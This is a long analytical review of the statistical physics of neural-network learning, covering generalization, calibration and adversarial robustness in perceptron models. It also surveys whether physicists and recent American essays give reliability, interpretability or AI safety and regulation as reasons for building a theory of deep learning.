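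Gabrié and colleagues give another example of a simple model that led to practical methods. In the perceptron with weights of ±1, most of the weight settings that fit the data are isolated, and no fast algorithm can find them. Successful algorithms end up in rare regions where many good settings lie close together, and the settings in these regions also generalize better. Physicists used this finding to design training methods that deliberately search for such regions, and applied them to deep networks.

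More recent work has strengthened the defense, but the objection remains. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a physics-like theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They cite exact results from 2025 for two-layer networks in which each hidden neuron squares its input, and solvable models of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. But they acknowledge that each nonlinear model captures only part of how networks learn, and that no framework unites these models. They also expect building up to large language models to take considerable time.

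They reply that a theory of one part can be useful before there is a theory of the whole. Their best example comes from networks with infinitely wide layers. If theorists divide the final weights by the square root of the width, the hidden features stay fixed during training. If they divide by the width itself, the features must change for the network to fit the data. Working out the right scaling for every layer produced a method that lets engineers tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one. This provides some of the guidance on training that Aubin had found missing. Even so, Simon and colleagues say that theory still plays little role in everyday deep learning practice.

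### Physicists, or a way of working?

The recipe is also a good test of Zdeborová's claim about who should do the work. Physicists, statisticians and applied mathematicians developed the idea for networks with one hidden layer. Simon and colleagues credit two papers with extending it to deep networks, one by Geiger and other physicists and the other by the machine-learning researchers Greg Yang and Edward Hu.

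Zdeborová's premises are that deep learning lacks an explanation and that existing researchers mostly either prove theorems or build products. If both are true, somebody should be doing careful experiments and explaining them with simple models, but it need not be a physicist. Machine-learning researchers ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels. Zdeborová's wording is narrower in places. She uses "also" in the title, and near the end she writes that understanding deep learning "requires physics methodology", which others can learn. In her 2019 slides, she concludes only that physics has many useful tools for such problems.

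Physicists do have a head start with some of those tools, such as the replica method, and have used it to reach results that other theorists wanted. Aubin and his co-authors showed that the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of networks can fit random labels, is closely related to the lowest energy of a spin-glass model, which physicists knew how to calculate. Statistical learning theory in turn gave predictions about the spin-glass energies. The physicists' tools are still improving, as the 2026 theory of deep networks from Barbier's group shows.

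Simon and colleagues say the physics community largely shaped their outlook, but they also describe statistics, information theory and neuroscience as complementary routes to the same goal. They say the study of deep learning has already changed from mathematics into an empirical science with researchers from many fields. If so, Zdeborová was right about the kind of work that was needed, but her argument that physicists in particular had to do it is weaker now that others are doing it too.

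A more basic challenge is that the explanation may not have been missing at all. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes the case that older theory already accounts for much of the puzzling generalization. It accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not, but recommends bounds that depend on the solution a network actually finds. In a simple bound of this type, the theorist gives every possible solution h a probability q(h) before seeing the data. For P independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

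test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/q(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2P],

where the test error is the average over new data from the same source. Suppose that someone can compress a trained network to 10,000 bits, so that q(h) = 2^(−10,000). With a million examples and δ = 0.01, its error on new data is at most about 6 percentage points higher than its training error. The network could have fitted random labels, but this doesn't matter, because the solution it found for the real labels is simple.

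This undercuts the broad claim that classical theory fails. The paper also supports the physicists on another point by reproducing the puzzling behavior with simple linear models. But the bound doesn't explain why gradient descent finds a simple solution when so many complicated ones also fit the data. Simon and colleagues say the same of the statistical approach in general, and argue that explaining this requires closely examining the training process, which is what the physicists study.

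Other critics question physicists' interest in surprising experiments. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that there is little evidence that many well-known oddities of deep learning occur in real applications, and that explaining them one at a time may be inefficient. The peak in test error seems open to this criticism, since Geiger and colleagues note that the common practice of stopping training early suppresses the effect behind it. But Jeffares and van der Schaar think such oddities are useful for refining broader theories. The peak served this purpose when Geiger and colleagues used it to check that random starting weights were the source of the noise.

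## Do they promise more reliable or more interpretable AI?

At the end of his 2023 paper on spin glasses, Mézard gives a practical reason for wanting a theory of deep learning. He writes that only a solid theory can turn a network's prediction from a "black-box best guess" into a statement that people can explain and justify, and "whose worst-case behaviour can be controlled". He is thus promising both interpretability, because people could explain a prediction, and reliability, because they would know how wrong it could be.

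Mézard doesn't define "controlled", but theorists commonly say they control a quantity when they can show it stays within known limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the word in this sense for the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new data from the same source. Mézard writes of control three more times in his short conclusion, and each time he means that theorists can describe something mathematically, not that they have authority over a machine.

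His hope is a little surprising because he complains that existing worst-case bounds are unrealistic. He evidently wants realistic guarantees, but he doesn't explain how the typical-case methods of physics would supply them.

Mézard's one practical suggestion, made in parentheses, is that it would be good practice to train networks to recognize inputs far from the "world" in which they trained and refuse to answer. Images of handwritten digits occupy only a thin, folded region of the space of all 784-pixel images. By the estimates he cites, the region has about 7 dimensions for a 1 and 13 for an 8, so nearly all possible images lie outside the world of a network trained on digits. He proposes no method, and his description suggests that one is hard to find because it is hard to say where such a folded region ends.

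*Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025), a review since published in Applied Physics Reviews, repeats Mézard's reason almost word for word. Pei writes that a solid theory would produce "interpretable, demonstrable statements whose worst-case behavior can be controlled". Pei cites Mézard's paper one sentence earlier, so the two passages are better counted as one argument than as two independent ones. Pei also lists other faults of neural networks, including bias, hallucination and vulnerability to attack, and concludes that research on their reliability and stability lags behind their use. But many of the review's proposals concern other matters, such as using quantum computers to simulate larger spin glasses.

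### A good student can still fail

The teacher-student perceptron is a good test of the promise because theorists understand it better than almost any other network. If training brings the overlap R between student and teacher to 0.99, the angle between their weight vectors is about 8 degrees, and the formula arccos(R)/π gives an error of 4.5 percent on random inputs.

Now scale both weight vectors to length 1 and give the student the input x = S − T. The two scores are

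S·x = 1 − R, and T·x = R − 1.

The student's score for the input S − T is positive and the teacher's is negative, so they classify it differently. This happens for every R below 1. Raising R to 0.9999 cuts the average error to 0.45 percent, but the student still misclassifies S − T.

A typical-case result therefore does not by itself bound the worst case. Self-averaging doesn't help, because it ensures that almost every training set of a given size leads to the same R but doesn't constrain which inputs arrive afterward.

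The ±1 perceptron is an exception after its jump to perfect generalization, when R is exactly 1 and the student is right on every input. This is a guarantee about even the worst input, but it requires a rule that the student can match perfectly.

### What typical-case theory can promise

Although the theory can't rule out mistakes, it can predict where they are likely. Let u be the student's score S·x, with S still of length 1. For Gaussian inputs, the teacher's score is Ru plus random noise of size √(1 − R²), so the student is right with probability

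Φ(R|u| / √(1 − R²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With R = 0.99, this probability is 76 percent at u = 0.1 and more than 99.9 percent at u = 0.5. A student that refused to answer whenever its score was between −0.3 and 0.3 would turn away about 24 percent of inputs, but it would be wrong on only about 0.1 percent of the rest. Mézard wanted networks to refuse unfamiliar inputs. These inputs are familiar but lie close to the boundary between the two answers.

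Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, turned a similar idea into a method. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the cases to which it gives a 70 percent probability turn out as predicted. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a perceptron that outputs probabilities, tends to be overconfident when there are about as many weights as examples. Li and Sur correct this by multiplying the student's normalized score by R and averaging the resulting probability over random noise of size √(1 − R²). The worse the student's weights, the closer the corrected probabilities are to an uninformed guess. Li and Sur proved that these probabilities become calibrated as the numbers of examples and weights grow together.

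They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, using 512 features that an existing image network had extracted from each. With 300 training examples, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.4 percentage points to 2.0. The usual remedy, which adjusts the probabilities using extra labeled examples, left a gap of 5.6 points with 100 extra examples and 2.6 with 500.

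The photographs were real, but Li and Sur generated the labels from a teacher of their own. They also gave the method the true angle between teacher and student, because their way of estimating it was unstable on real data. The experiment therefore shows how well the correction works when the angle is known, and estimating the angle may be the hard part for real networks. Li and Sur are statisticians at Harvard, not physicists, but they build partly on earlier calibration work by Loureiro, Krzakala, Zdeborová and a co-author.

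Calibration does not protect a model against someone who chooses inputs to cause mistakes. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, studied this problem with a linear teacher and student. They begin with a well-known picture of a panda that a network misclassifies after subtle changes. People still see a panda, so the network is wrong. If the changes had turned the panda into a different animal, a new answer might have been correct. They therefore define a "consistent" attack as one that changes the student's answer but leaves the teacher's score unchanged.

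For a perceptron, this means moving the input at right angles to T. Such a move affects the student's score only through the part of S that is perpendicular to T, which has length √(1 − R²). To bring a score of u to zero, the move must have a length of at least

|u| / √(1 − R²).

With R = 0.99 and u = 1 this is about 7, on a scale where a typical input has length √N. No shorter move of this kind can change the answer. This is the sort of worst-case guarantee that Mézard wanted, but it covers only a single input and a limited class of changes, and calculating it requires knowing R.

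Averaging over Gaussian inputs gives the fraction of them on which a move of length s can change the student's answer:

2Φ(s√(1 − R²)) − 1.

A student with R = 0.99 is right on more than 95 percent of random inputs. If N = 10,000, a typical input has length 100, and moving inputs by 1 percent of their length changes this student's answer on up to 11 percent of them. Moving them by 10 percent changes it on up to 84 percent.

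Vilucchio and colleagues also calculated these errors for students that had learned from data, including some trained to resist attacks. In one of their cases, an s of about 1 flipped half of the labels. The theory agreed well with simulations on 500-component inputs, where an s of that size moves the input by 4 or 5 percent of its length. More training data made the students harder to fool. But when the weights are continuous, even the best possible student has R below 1 after any fixed number of examples per weight, so some attacks still succeed.

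This work combines the worst-case and typical-case traditions by allowing the worst small change to each input while assuming that the inputs and training data are typical. Its predictions are exact under those assumptions, but they are limited to a linear classifier and Gaussian data.

Theorists can also predict what happens when the data change, provided that someone specifies the change. Suppose that the teacher stays the same, but that new inputs vary k times as widely in the direction where the student's weights are wrong. If θ is the original angle between the weight vectors, the error becomes

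arctan(k tan θ)/π.

For R = 0.99, the error rises from 4.5 percent to 13 percent when k = 3, and to 31 percent when k = 10. Zdeborová worries about a similar problem in networks that train on simulated particle collisions and then have to classify real ones.

No such formula covers every possible change. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that a model can perform well on changed data only if the old and new data are related in some way, and that theorists should state the relation they assume. If the inputs change but the rule stays the same, what the student learned may still be useful. If the rule changes too, the student's overlap with the old teacher no longer determines its error, because the teacher is now different.

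*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies an important case, where a network learns one task and then trains further on another. It uses the replica method to derive an exact formula for the final error. The formula applies to diagonal linear networks, which are far simpler than the networks people use, but it covers a change of task, which the older calculations for a single fixed teacher did not.

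### What would count as an explanation?

Physicists have less to offer on interpretability. Mézard asks how a network builds up information from layer to layer. He notes that in image networks the early layers detect edges, later ones detect larger features, and the last ones identify what the picture shows. Theorists have begun to model data built from parts in this way, though he calls the first attempts "rather rudimentary". He hopes for a theory with fairly few order parameters, which are quantities that summarize the state of a very large system.

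The overlap R, an order parameter, explains why a student with thousands of weights is wrong on 4.5 percent of inputs without anyone examining the individual weights, but it doesn't explain why the student gave a particular answer to a particular input. A patient who asks why a network recommended surgery wants an explanation of that recommendation, not the network's average error.

According to Pei's review, artificial neural networks have nothing that corresponds to an order parameter, and physicists may need one network to help them understand the phases of another. The second network might be useful for classifying networks, but people would then have two black boxes to interpret. Some recent American essays make a more direct connection by presenting theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the features and circuits inside trained networks.

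### A case from computational science

Coveney and Highfield (2026), in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, make reliability and interpretability central to their argument, whereas Mézard gives these topics one sentence. Coveney and Highfield complain that current AI systems lack proper uncertainty estimates and give no insight into mechanisms. But neither comes from the spin-glass tradition. Coveney works in computational science at University College London, and Highfield is at the Science Museum in London.

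Their standard comes from engineering simulations, where researchers check that a program solves its equations correctly, compare its results with reality and estimate how large its errors may be. They call a prediction that passes these tests "actionable", meaning that a doctor could use it to treat a patient because it is reliable within a stated margin of error. This is close to what Mézard means by controlling worst-case behavior, but it states the guarantee's purpose more precisely.

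Coveney and Highfield believe that physical models have an advantage in dealing with uncertainty because their parameters stand for real quantities. If one parameter causes most of the uncertainty in a simulation, researchers know what to measure better, whereas nobody knows how to adjust the few weights that might cause most of the uncertainty in a neural network. Engineers can estimate a network's uncertainty, for example by switching off some of its neurons at random and seeing how much the answer varies, but Coveney and Highfield think these methods usually underestimate it.

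Coveney and Highfield cite an experiment as evidence that networks lack mechanistic insight. Researchers trained a model on the orbits of planets and other bodies, but when they adapted it to new physics tasks, it failed to apply Newton's laws and relied instead on shortcuts specific to each task. Coveney and Highfield propose "Big AI", which would build physical laws and symmetries into learning systems. They mainly want engineers to build different networks, whereas Mézard wants to explain the ones engineers already use.

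That makes Coveney and Highfield's promise easier to keep in some fields and impossible in others. A conservation law restricts what a fluid simulation can predict even when the training data run out. But they acknowledge that their approach needs well-understood equations, which economics and social systems often lack. Much of what people ask language models to do seems to lack them too. Coveney and Highfield rate physics-informed AI as "high" on interpretability and "strong" on uncertainty, but these ratings are their judgments rather than measurements.

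They point out that real data are rarely Gaussian, and that anyone who assumes otherwise may underestimate rare events. This criticism also applies to the statistical physics of learning. Li and Sur partly answer it, because their method also worked in simulations with two other kinds of random input, and they expect it to work for other data without too many extreme values. This is reassuring for many averages, but the Gaussian calculations may fail when extreme values are common, which is when reliability matters most.

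## Do AI risk, control or alignment appear among the reasons?

Physicists who study learning seldom mention misuse, loss of control or systems that pursue the wrong aims, though they sometimes write that they want AI to be more reliable or easier to interpret. In ten recent texts from the field, the only reason that counts as AI risk is Ariosto's concern about a car crash.

Four of the ten sources are reviews or essays. Three were discussed earlier: Zdeborová's 2020 comment, Mézard's 2023 paper and the review by Huang and Deng. The fourth, Zecchina and Perrupato's *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), traces Parisi's influence on computer science for a book in his honor. Four more sources are for students. Decelle's *Fundamental problems in Statistical Physics XIV* (2022) introduces physicists to machine learning, and Loureiro and Maillard's *Statistical physics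 of learning* (2026) opens a week-long course in Paris. The other two are Hohm's Berlin notes and ENS-PSL's *From statistical physics to machine learning & back*, which describes a master's course that Giulio Biroli and Marylou Gabrié teach in Paris. The remaining sources are Ariosto's thesis and Quanta Magazine's 2024 interview with Zdeborová, *The Computer Scientist Who Builds Big Pictures From Small Details*.

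The table lists the reasons found by searching for safety-related terms ("safety", "risk", "control", "alignment", "misuse", "harm", "trust", "reliable", "interpretable" and "black box") and reading every hit in context. Each row applies only to the parts of the text given in its second column.

| Text | Parts compared | Explaining generalization | Curiosity | Reliability | Interpretability | Better engineering | Physics or neuroscience | Risk, control or alignment |
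|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zdeborová (2020) | Whole comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Decelle | Opening, Boltzmann machines, conclusion | Yes | | | | | | |
| Mézard (2023) | Main argument, conclusion | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| Ariosto | Abstract, motivation, chapter plan | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | | Yes, narrowly |
| Quanta Magazine | Whole interview | Yes | Yes | | | Yes | | |
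| Hohm | Introduction, language models, outlook | Yes | | | | | | |
| Loureiro and Maillard | Introductory slides | Yes | Yes | | | | | |
| Zecchina and Perrupato | Main text | Yes | | | | | Yes | |
| Huang and Deng | Main text | Yes | | | | | | |
| ENS-PSL | Course page | Yes | | | | | Yes | |

An empty cell means only that the authors don't give that reason there. The entries for the master's course interpret the text generously, because Biroli and Gabrié mostly describe what they will teach. They want to show that ideas from physics help with theoretical questions about machine learning, and that generative AI helps physicists with their calculations.

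### Risk, control and alignment as technical terms

Huang and Deng's review mentions risk, control and alignment, and once a "harmful" kind of learning, but only as technical terms. A word count would therefore wrongly suggest that the review is about AI safety.

They define the "empirical risk" as

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

which is the average error, measured by ℓ, that a network with weights θ makes on its n training examples. This is simply the training loss. Loureiro and Maillard add the "population risk", the average cost of the network's errors over all the data it might meet. Their slides make the difference vivid with a function that returns the stored answer for every training example and zero for anything else. Its empirical risk is zero, yet it has only memorized.

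The statistical term is partly related to the everyday one, since both concern the expected loss from mistakes. A theorist could include serious harm in the loss, but would have to give it a far larger value than an ordinary mistake and know how often the dangerous situation arises. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, an error on one input in a million adds only a millionth to the population risk, even if it kills someone. Neither text attempts to account for such harm.

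"Control" mostly occurs in "control parameter", which can be the number of weights or the amount of data. Zecchina and Perrupato give a clear example from random satisfiability, a standard hard problem in computer science. A computer has to set N variables to true or false so that they satisfy αN random conditions, each involving three of the variables. The control parameter is α, the number of conditions per variable, which theorists vary to change the problem's difficulty. Spin-glass methods predict that in large problems a solution almost always exists when α is below about 4.267 and almost never exists above it. With 100,000 variables, it is typically possible to satisfy 420,000 conditions but not 430,000.

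Huang and Deng also write that engineers' settings control the effective temperature of training, which is proportional to η/S. Here η is the size of each training step and S is the number of examples used to compute it. An engineer who chooses these settings controls the noise in a training run, which is very different from controlling what the finished system does.

"Alignment" has several meanings in the review, and the most important concerns that same noise. Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, so it points in a slightly wrong direction, and these errors tend to be largest where the loss curves most sharply. A short calculation shows why theorists care. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss along one direction is hx²/2, where h is the curvature and x the distance from the bottom. If c is the variance of the noise in that direction, then in the approximation that Huang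 and Deng use, the noise adds an average loss of

ηc/(4S).

When c is the same everywhere, sharp and flat valleys carry the same penalty. When c is proportional to h, a valley ten times as sharp carries ten times the penalty, so training tends to favor flat valleys, which many theorists associate with good generalization. Huang and Deng warn that this connection is subtle and that uneven noise in the labels can reverse the preference. Elsewhere in the review, neurons "align" with a teacher's weights, and researchers re-align the neurons of two trained networks to compare them. All these uses of the word are geometric and unrelated to the aims of an AI system.

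"Harmful" describes overfitting that makes a network perform worse on new data, unlike "benign" overfitting, in which a network fits even the mistakes in its training labels and still performs well.

The word "robustness" can mislead in the same way. Zecchina and Perrupato use it for networks whose training examples lie well clear of the boundary between the two answers. They mean protection against noise, which they value because they connect it with generalization. A network with this protection can still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. In a perceptron with N weights of ±1 and inputs scaled to a length of about 1, a solution has margin κ if its score on every training example is on the correct side of zero by at least κ. Random noise of length s typically changes the score by about s, so with κ = 0.5, noise a tenth as long as the input almost never changes the answer. An attacker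 who knows the weights can push every input component in the worst direction, and then needs a change of length only κ/√N, which is half a percent of the input's length for N = 10,000.

### The reasons in the two newest reviews

Huang and Deng mention neither harm nor human oversight in their opening or their outlook. They mention foundation models in their first sentence. These are the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots and the subject of most worries about AI, but the problem Huang and Deng raise is the usual gap between theory and practice. In their outlook, they ask for theories of more modern architectures and more realistic data. Their most ambitious question is whether large classes of networks obey the same laws, as many materials do near a phase transition.

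A safety reason might still be hidden in the technical middle of the review. The nearest thing to one is a remark that the neural tangent kernel has become a "diagnostic and interpretive tool". For two inputs x and x′, this kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where f is the network's output and ∇ its gradient with respect to the weights. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the answer to x. In extremely wide networks with lazy training, it stays constant while the network learns, so all the changes add up to

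f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ a_i Θ(x, x_i),

where f₀ is the output before training and the numbers a_i depend on the course of training. The sum has one term for each training example.

One could use this formula to explain a particular answer by listing the examples that contributed most to it. A doctor might want such an explanation from a network that reads scans. Huang and Deng don't suggest this use. The uses they list are mainly for engineers, such as predicting whether and how fast a network will train, or choosing its architecture. They also point out that a constant kernel can't describe feature learning, so the explanation would be least accurate for networks that learn features, which are the ones people most want to understand.

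Huang works in Tokyo, and Deng in Hefei and Shanghai, so the omission of AI risk isn't limited to Europe. A single review can't establish how physicists in Japan and China see the subject in general, but it is evidence against explaining the omission by European habits alone.

Zecchina and Perrupato wrote their chapter as a tribute. They explain that physicists found new challenges in random satisfiability and similar problems, including why algorithms suddenly become slow. Their discussion of neural networks starts from two surprises much like Breiman's puzzles: simple training methods don't get stuck, and oversized networks don't overfit.

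Their answer relies on the rare, dense clusters of solutions that Gabrié and colleagues also describe. For a perceptron with weights of ±1 and random labels, solutions exist up to about 0.83 examples per weight. The densest cluster seems to break apart at about 0.77, and Zecchina and Perrupato report the conjecture that learning is hard for any algorithm beyond that point. They add that this difficulty might be useful in cryptography, which needs functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This is the closest they come to discussing security, and it concerns protecting information from people rather than risks from AI.

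### What students hear

Loureiro and Maillard use the example of a fridge to introduce the idea of a theory of machine learning. Physicists look for the laws that govern a fridge, while engineers want to know how to build a good one. Similarly, theorists look for the principles that govern learning, while engineers build state-of-the-art networks. In this comparison, understanding is a goal in its own right.

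The slides then go through Breiman's three questions and remark that his suggested approach, which they summarize as simple models, experiments and flexible mathematics, "smells of" physics. They also point out practical benefits. One slide quotes an inventor of support vector machines, a widely used classification method, who recalled that an algorithm by Mézard and Werner Krauth had caught their attention beforehand. The slides present physics as useful to engineers, but not as a way to make AI safer.

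Decelle gives a similar reason in his notes, that statistical physics can bring new fundamental questions about learning machines and new tools to analyze them. He uses the phrase "black-box" only to say that he will avoid such elements in his teaching because they make the basic ideas harder to see.

Decelle describes one result that is relevant to reliability. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. It starts from a random state and repeatedly updates its neurons at random. If engineers always train it with the same small number of updates, it can learn to produce good examples after that number, but if it runs longer, it moves on to states that usually represent the data poorly. Testing the machine only under the training conditions would therefore give a misleadingly good impression. Decelle presents this as a fact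 about training methods and draws no wider lesson. His open questions concern the role of the data, the number of hidden neurons, how to measure a generative model's performance and whether different training runs find similar solutions.

Hohm gets closer to commercial AI than most of these teachers. He explains the transformer step by step and shows that a language model samples its next word from the same kind of probability distribution that describes a magnet. The "temperature" setting that makes a chatbot's text more varied is also a temperature in the physicist's sense.

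In his outlook he compares deep learning to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, and asks whether there are precise observations that need a theory. Language models produce surprisingly intricate text, he writes, but it isn't clear what a theory should do about that. He settles on two candidates, which ChatGPT had partly suggested to him. One is the peak in test error that Geiger and colleagues had tried to explain. The other is the scaling law for language models, in which the loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

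L ∝ N^(−0.076).

Using ten times as many parameters reduces the loss by about 16 percent, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many. Hohm finds it tempting to look for a statistical mechanics behind such regularities. Here too, the research aims to explain why deep learning works so well.

### The exception

Ariosto says more about trust than any of the others. He expects neural networks to assist or even replace people in many decisions, and his examples include self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and fraud detection. He asks how anyone can trust an algorithm without knowing whether it is impartial, fair, predictable and able to withstand attacks. In his abstract, he hopes this line of research will lead to "more interpretable and transparent" AI.

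He has ties to the field. Goldt was a referee and an examiner of the thesis, and another examiner came from Sapienza.

His research is only loosely connected to these worries, and none of its three main chapters is about fairness or attacks. The first gives a new bound on a network's error on new data. The bound depends on the size of the last layer instead of the total number of weights, and improves on classical bounds by several orders of magnitude. Another chapter studies networks whose layers have about as many neurons as there are training examples. In the last, he asks when a network learns the structure of its data and when it merely memorizes, which is the question most relevant to interpretability.

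Ariosto's example also fits somewhat poorly with his method. He defends statistical physics on the grounds that average cases are more informative than worst cases. But an odd patch of asphalt that a car mistakes for another vehicle is a rare input, and good average performance is little evidence of how a system handles rare inputs. Ariosto shows that a physicist in this tradition can regard preventing accidents as a reason for the work, though he doesn't show that the work prevents them.

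### Zdeborová's interview

Researchers may discuss the dangers of AI outside reviews and lectures, such as in interviews. But Zdeborová didn't mention any dangers when she spoke to Quanta Magazine in October 2024, nearly two years after the release of ChatGPT, and the interviewer didn't ask about them. Much of the conversation was about using physics to understand language models, and she used the word "alignment" only to describe atoms in a magnet.

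Her reasons were mostly curiosity and a wish to explain. As a teenager she had been "mesmerized" by an Isaac Asimov novel in which a mathematician predicts the future of a civilization by averaging over billions of people, and statistical physics later gave her the same feeling. She now hopes for a "thermodynamics of machine learning", which she calls "probably" completely unreasonable. Like Hohm, she is thinking of the steam engine, which powered the Industrial Revolution decades before anyone understood it. She also had a practical reason. If theorists know how much data a task requires in principle, they can tell whether a better algorithm is worth looking for.

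Two of her examples come close to the subject of safety. She and her colleagues had found that a simplified language model changed suddenly as the number of training examples increased. Below a threshold it relied only on the positions of words, and above it only on their meanings. She called this "a baby step" toward understanding how large models suddenly acquire abilities such as arithmetic. A theory that predicted such jumps would help people judge whether a new model is dangerous, but she didn't make that argument.

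The other example was graph coloring, where connected points must have different colors and only three colors are allowed. She pointed out that nobody can say when most algorithms will succeed, which sounds like a question about reliability. Anyone can check a finished coloring by looking at each connection, though, so a failure is obvious and does no harm. A medical diagnosis or a long answer from a chatbot is much harder to check.

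The magazine condensed and edited the interview, and an interview about research is a poor guide to someone's views on public questions. Researchers can sign a statement on AI risk, or advise a government about it, without mentioning it in such an interview.

### Why the texts might be silent

The kind of text partly explains why AI risk isn't mentioned. Zecchina and Perrupato were honoring a colleague, and Huang and Deng were surveying results for a physics journal. The best evidence is that the same people give different reasons in different places. Zdeborová raised reliability and interpretability in her 2020 comment but not in the interview. In 2025, she, Loureiro and Vilucchio published their study of how attackers can fool a simple classifier. A year later, Loureiro's introductory slides for the Paris course didn't mention attacks. He had studied the problem, so leaving it out of the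 slides doesn't show that he was indifferent to it. Leaving out AI risk may not show indifference either. Still, Zdeborová's comment was an essay meant to persuade, with plenty of room for worries about AI, and it didn't mention AI risk.

Physicists may also regard safety as somebody else's job. Ariosto comes closest to saying so when he sets ethical problems aside to concentrate on technical ones. Loureiro and Maillard divide the work between theorists who look for principles and engineers who build networks, but don't say which group should worry about harm. This division is only suggestive, because they were explaining what a theory is rather than assigning responsibilities.

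A third possible reason for leaving safety out is that the models physicists study are too different from the systems people use. Physicists readily admit the difference. Huang and Deng call a unified theory of modern foundation models an open challenge, and Decelle writes that researchers still understand little of how even restricted Boltzmann machines learn from real data. Researchers who can't yet explain these simpler models may well hesitate to promise that their work will make AI safer. But physicists still cite widely used systems to show that their subject is important, as Huang and Deng do with foundation models, and Mézard still hoped for guarantees about worst-case behavior. None of them gives the difference as a reason for leaving safety out.

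Hohm's outlook suggests another explanation, based on how physicists choose problems. He wants observations precise enough to need a theory, and he finds them in error curves and scaling laws. Zdeborová looks for sharp transitions in simplified settings, and Huang and Deng look for limits in which they can solve the equations. Someone who chooses problems this way will pass over deception or misuse until there is a curve to explain. Hohm states his criterion explicitly, but he applies it to language models in general and never mentions safety.

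In the passages compared here, nobody argues that AI is harmless or that warnings about it are exaggerated. Some authors may think so, and others may be deeply worried, but they don't discuss the question.

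## How do recent American essays make safety a reason, and does the argument hold?

Two American essays from 2026 give safety as a reason for building a theory of deep learning. Surya Ganguli of Stanford published one of them in the journal Dædalus. He co-wrote the 2023 review by Gabrié and colleagues and directs the Simons Collaboration on the physics of learning. The other essay is the paper in which Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors proposed learning mechanics. The two essays are not entirely independent, because Ganguli supervised Kunin's doctorate.

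### Ganguli's appeal to urgency

Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, finds it alarming that scientists barely understand what AI systems can do or how they fail. He sees a "fierce urgency" to understand AI better, so that it will be trustworthy, robust and "aligned with human needs". He explicitly gives both reliability and alignment as reasons, and uses "aligned" in the AI safety sense.

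The sentence ends the third paragraph of a fourteen-page essay, and Ganguli doesn't discuss trust or alignment again. He never mentions misuse or loss of human control. He returns to robustness, mainly in one paragraph on adversarial attacks, which still fool image classifiers and language models. He proposes building different systems, and imagines that more robust networks will emerge from AI that learns from less data and uses less energy, as brains do. He doesn't explain why efficiency would make networks more robust.

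Nearly all of the essay gives reasons other than safety. The part on physics is mostly about why training works. Suppose that at a flat point of the loss, each of N directions independently has an equal chance of leading up or down. The network would be trapped if they all led up, and the chance of that is 2^(−N), or less than one in 10^30 for only 100 directions. Real directions are neither independent nor evenly balanced, but the calculation helps explain why Ganguli expects traps only near the bottom of the landscape, where most directions lead up.

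The part on neuroscience is about efficiency. A language model trains on about ten trillion words, whereas a person encounters about a hundred million. A brain runs on 20 watts, and training a language model can take tens of megawatts. Ganguli then turns to computers made of atoms and light, and to "digital twins", computer models of brains that might help explain consciousness. He uses "control" here to mean stimulating a brain to produce a desired effect, such as weaker epileptic seizures.

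Near the end of his essay, Ganguli comes close to a safety argument. He points out that engineers don't strictly need to understand an AI's results if they can check them, as they can check a proof or test a drug. Nobody can check in this way that a system is aligned with human needs, which would be a good reason to seek understanding urgently. Ganguli instead defends understanding by appealing to "the joy of insight". He also calls recursive self-improvement "tantalizing", referring to theorem-proving systems that learn from each new proof. He doesn't discuss the view of many safety researchers that self-improving AI is one of the most dangerous possibilities.

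### The argument from regulation

Simon and colleagues give safety a more definite place by dividing their reasons into scientific, practical and safety-related ones. The scientific reason is that a theory might reveal principles of intelligence that also apply to brains. The practical one is that engineers could get better models from the same data and computing power, with less trial and error. The safety argument takes up a paragraph of four sentences, and runs as follows:

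1. Increasingly powerful AI will probably need some form of regulation.
2. It is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.
3. With a good theory, people could identify the variables, mechanisms and principles that matter in large models.
4. This would give them the clarity they need for reliability, oversight and control.
5. One way to get there is to give mechanistic interpretability firmer foundations.

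Simon and colleagues don't define "control", but since it appears alongside "regulation" and "oversight", it must mean human direction of AI rather than a tunable parameter. Their reason is therefore about safety, and such reasons were almost absent from the ten texts compared earlier.

Simon is unsure how much weight to give safety as a reason. In *learning mechanics*, an interview by Imbue, the AI company that funds his work, he was confident that AI would need regulation but "never quite sure" how central a motive this should be.

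The second step is weaker than it looks. Regulators approve some medicines on the evidence of trials although nobody fully understands how they work, and they could likewise require AI companies to test their models and report accidents. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's technology chief, replied in the interview that someone who knows a bridge only as a black box can say that it hasn't fallen down yet, but not much more. The comparison with medicines also has limits, because people can use a language model in ways that no tester thought of. A theory would be valuable if it told regulators what to expect in those cases.

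Simon wants a language for describing AI systems that goes beyond the number of words they trained on and the number of arithmetic operations they use. Lawmakers rely on such numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 100 billion weights exceeds that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The count is the same whatever the text is about, so regulators could use a better measure.

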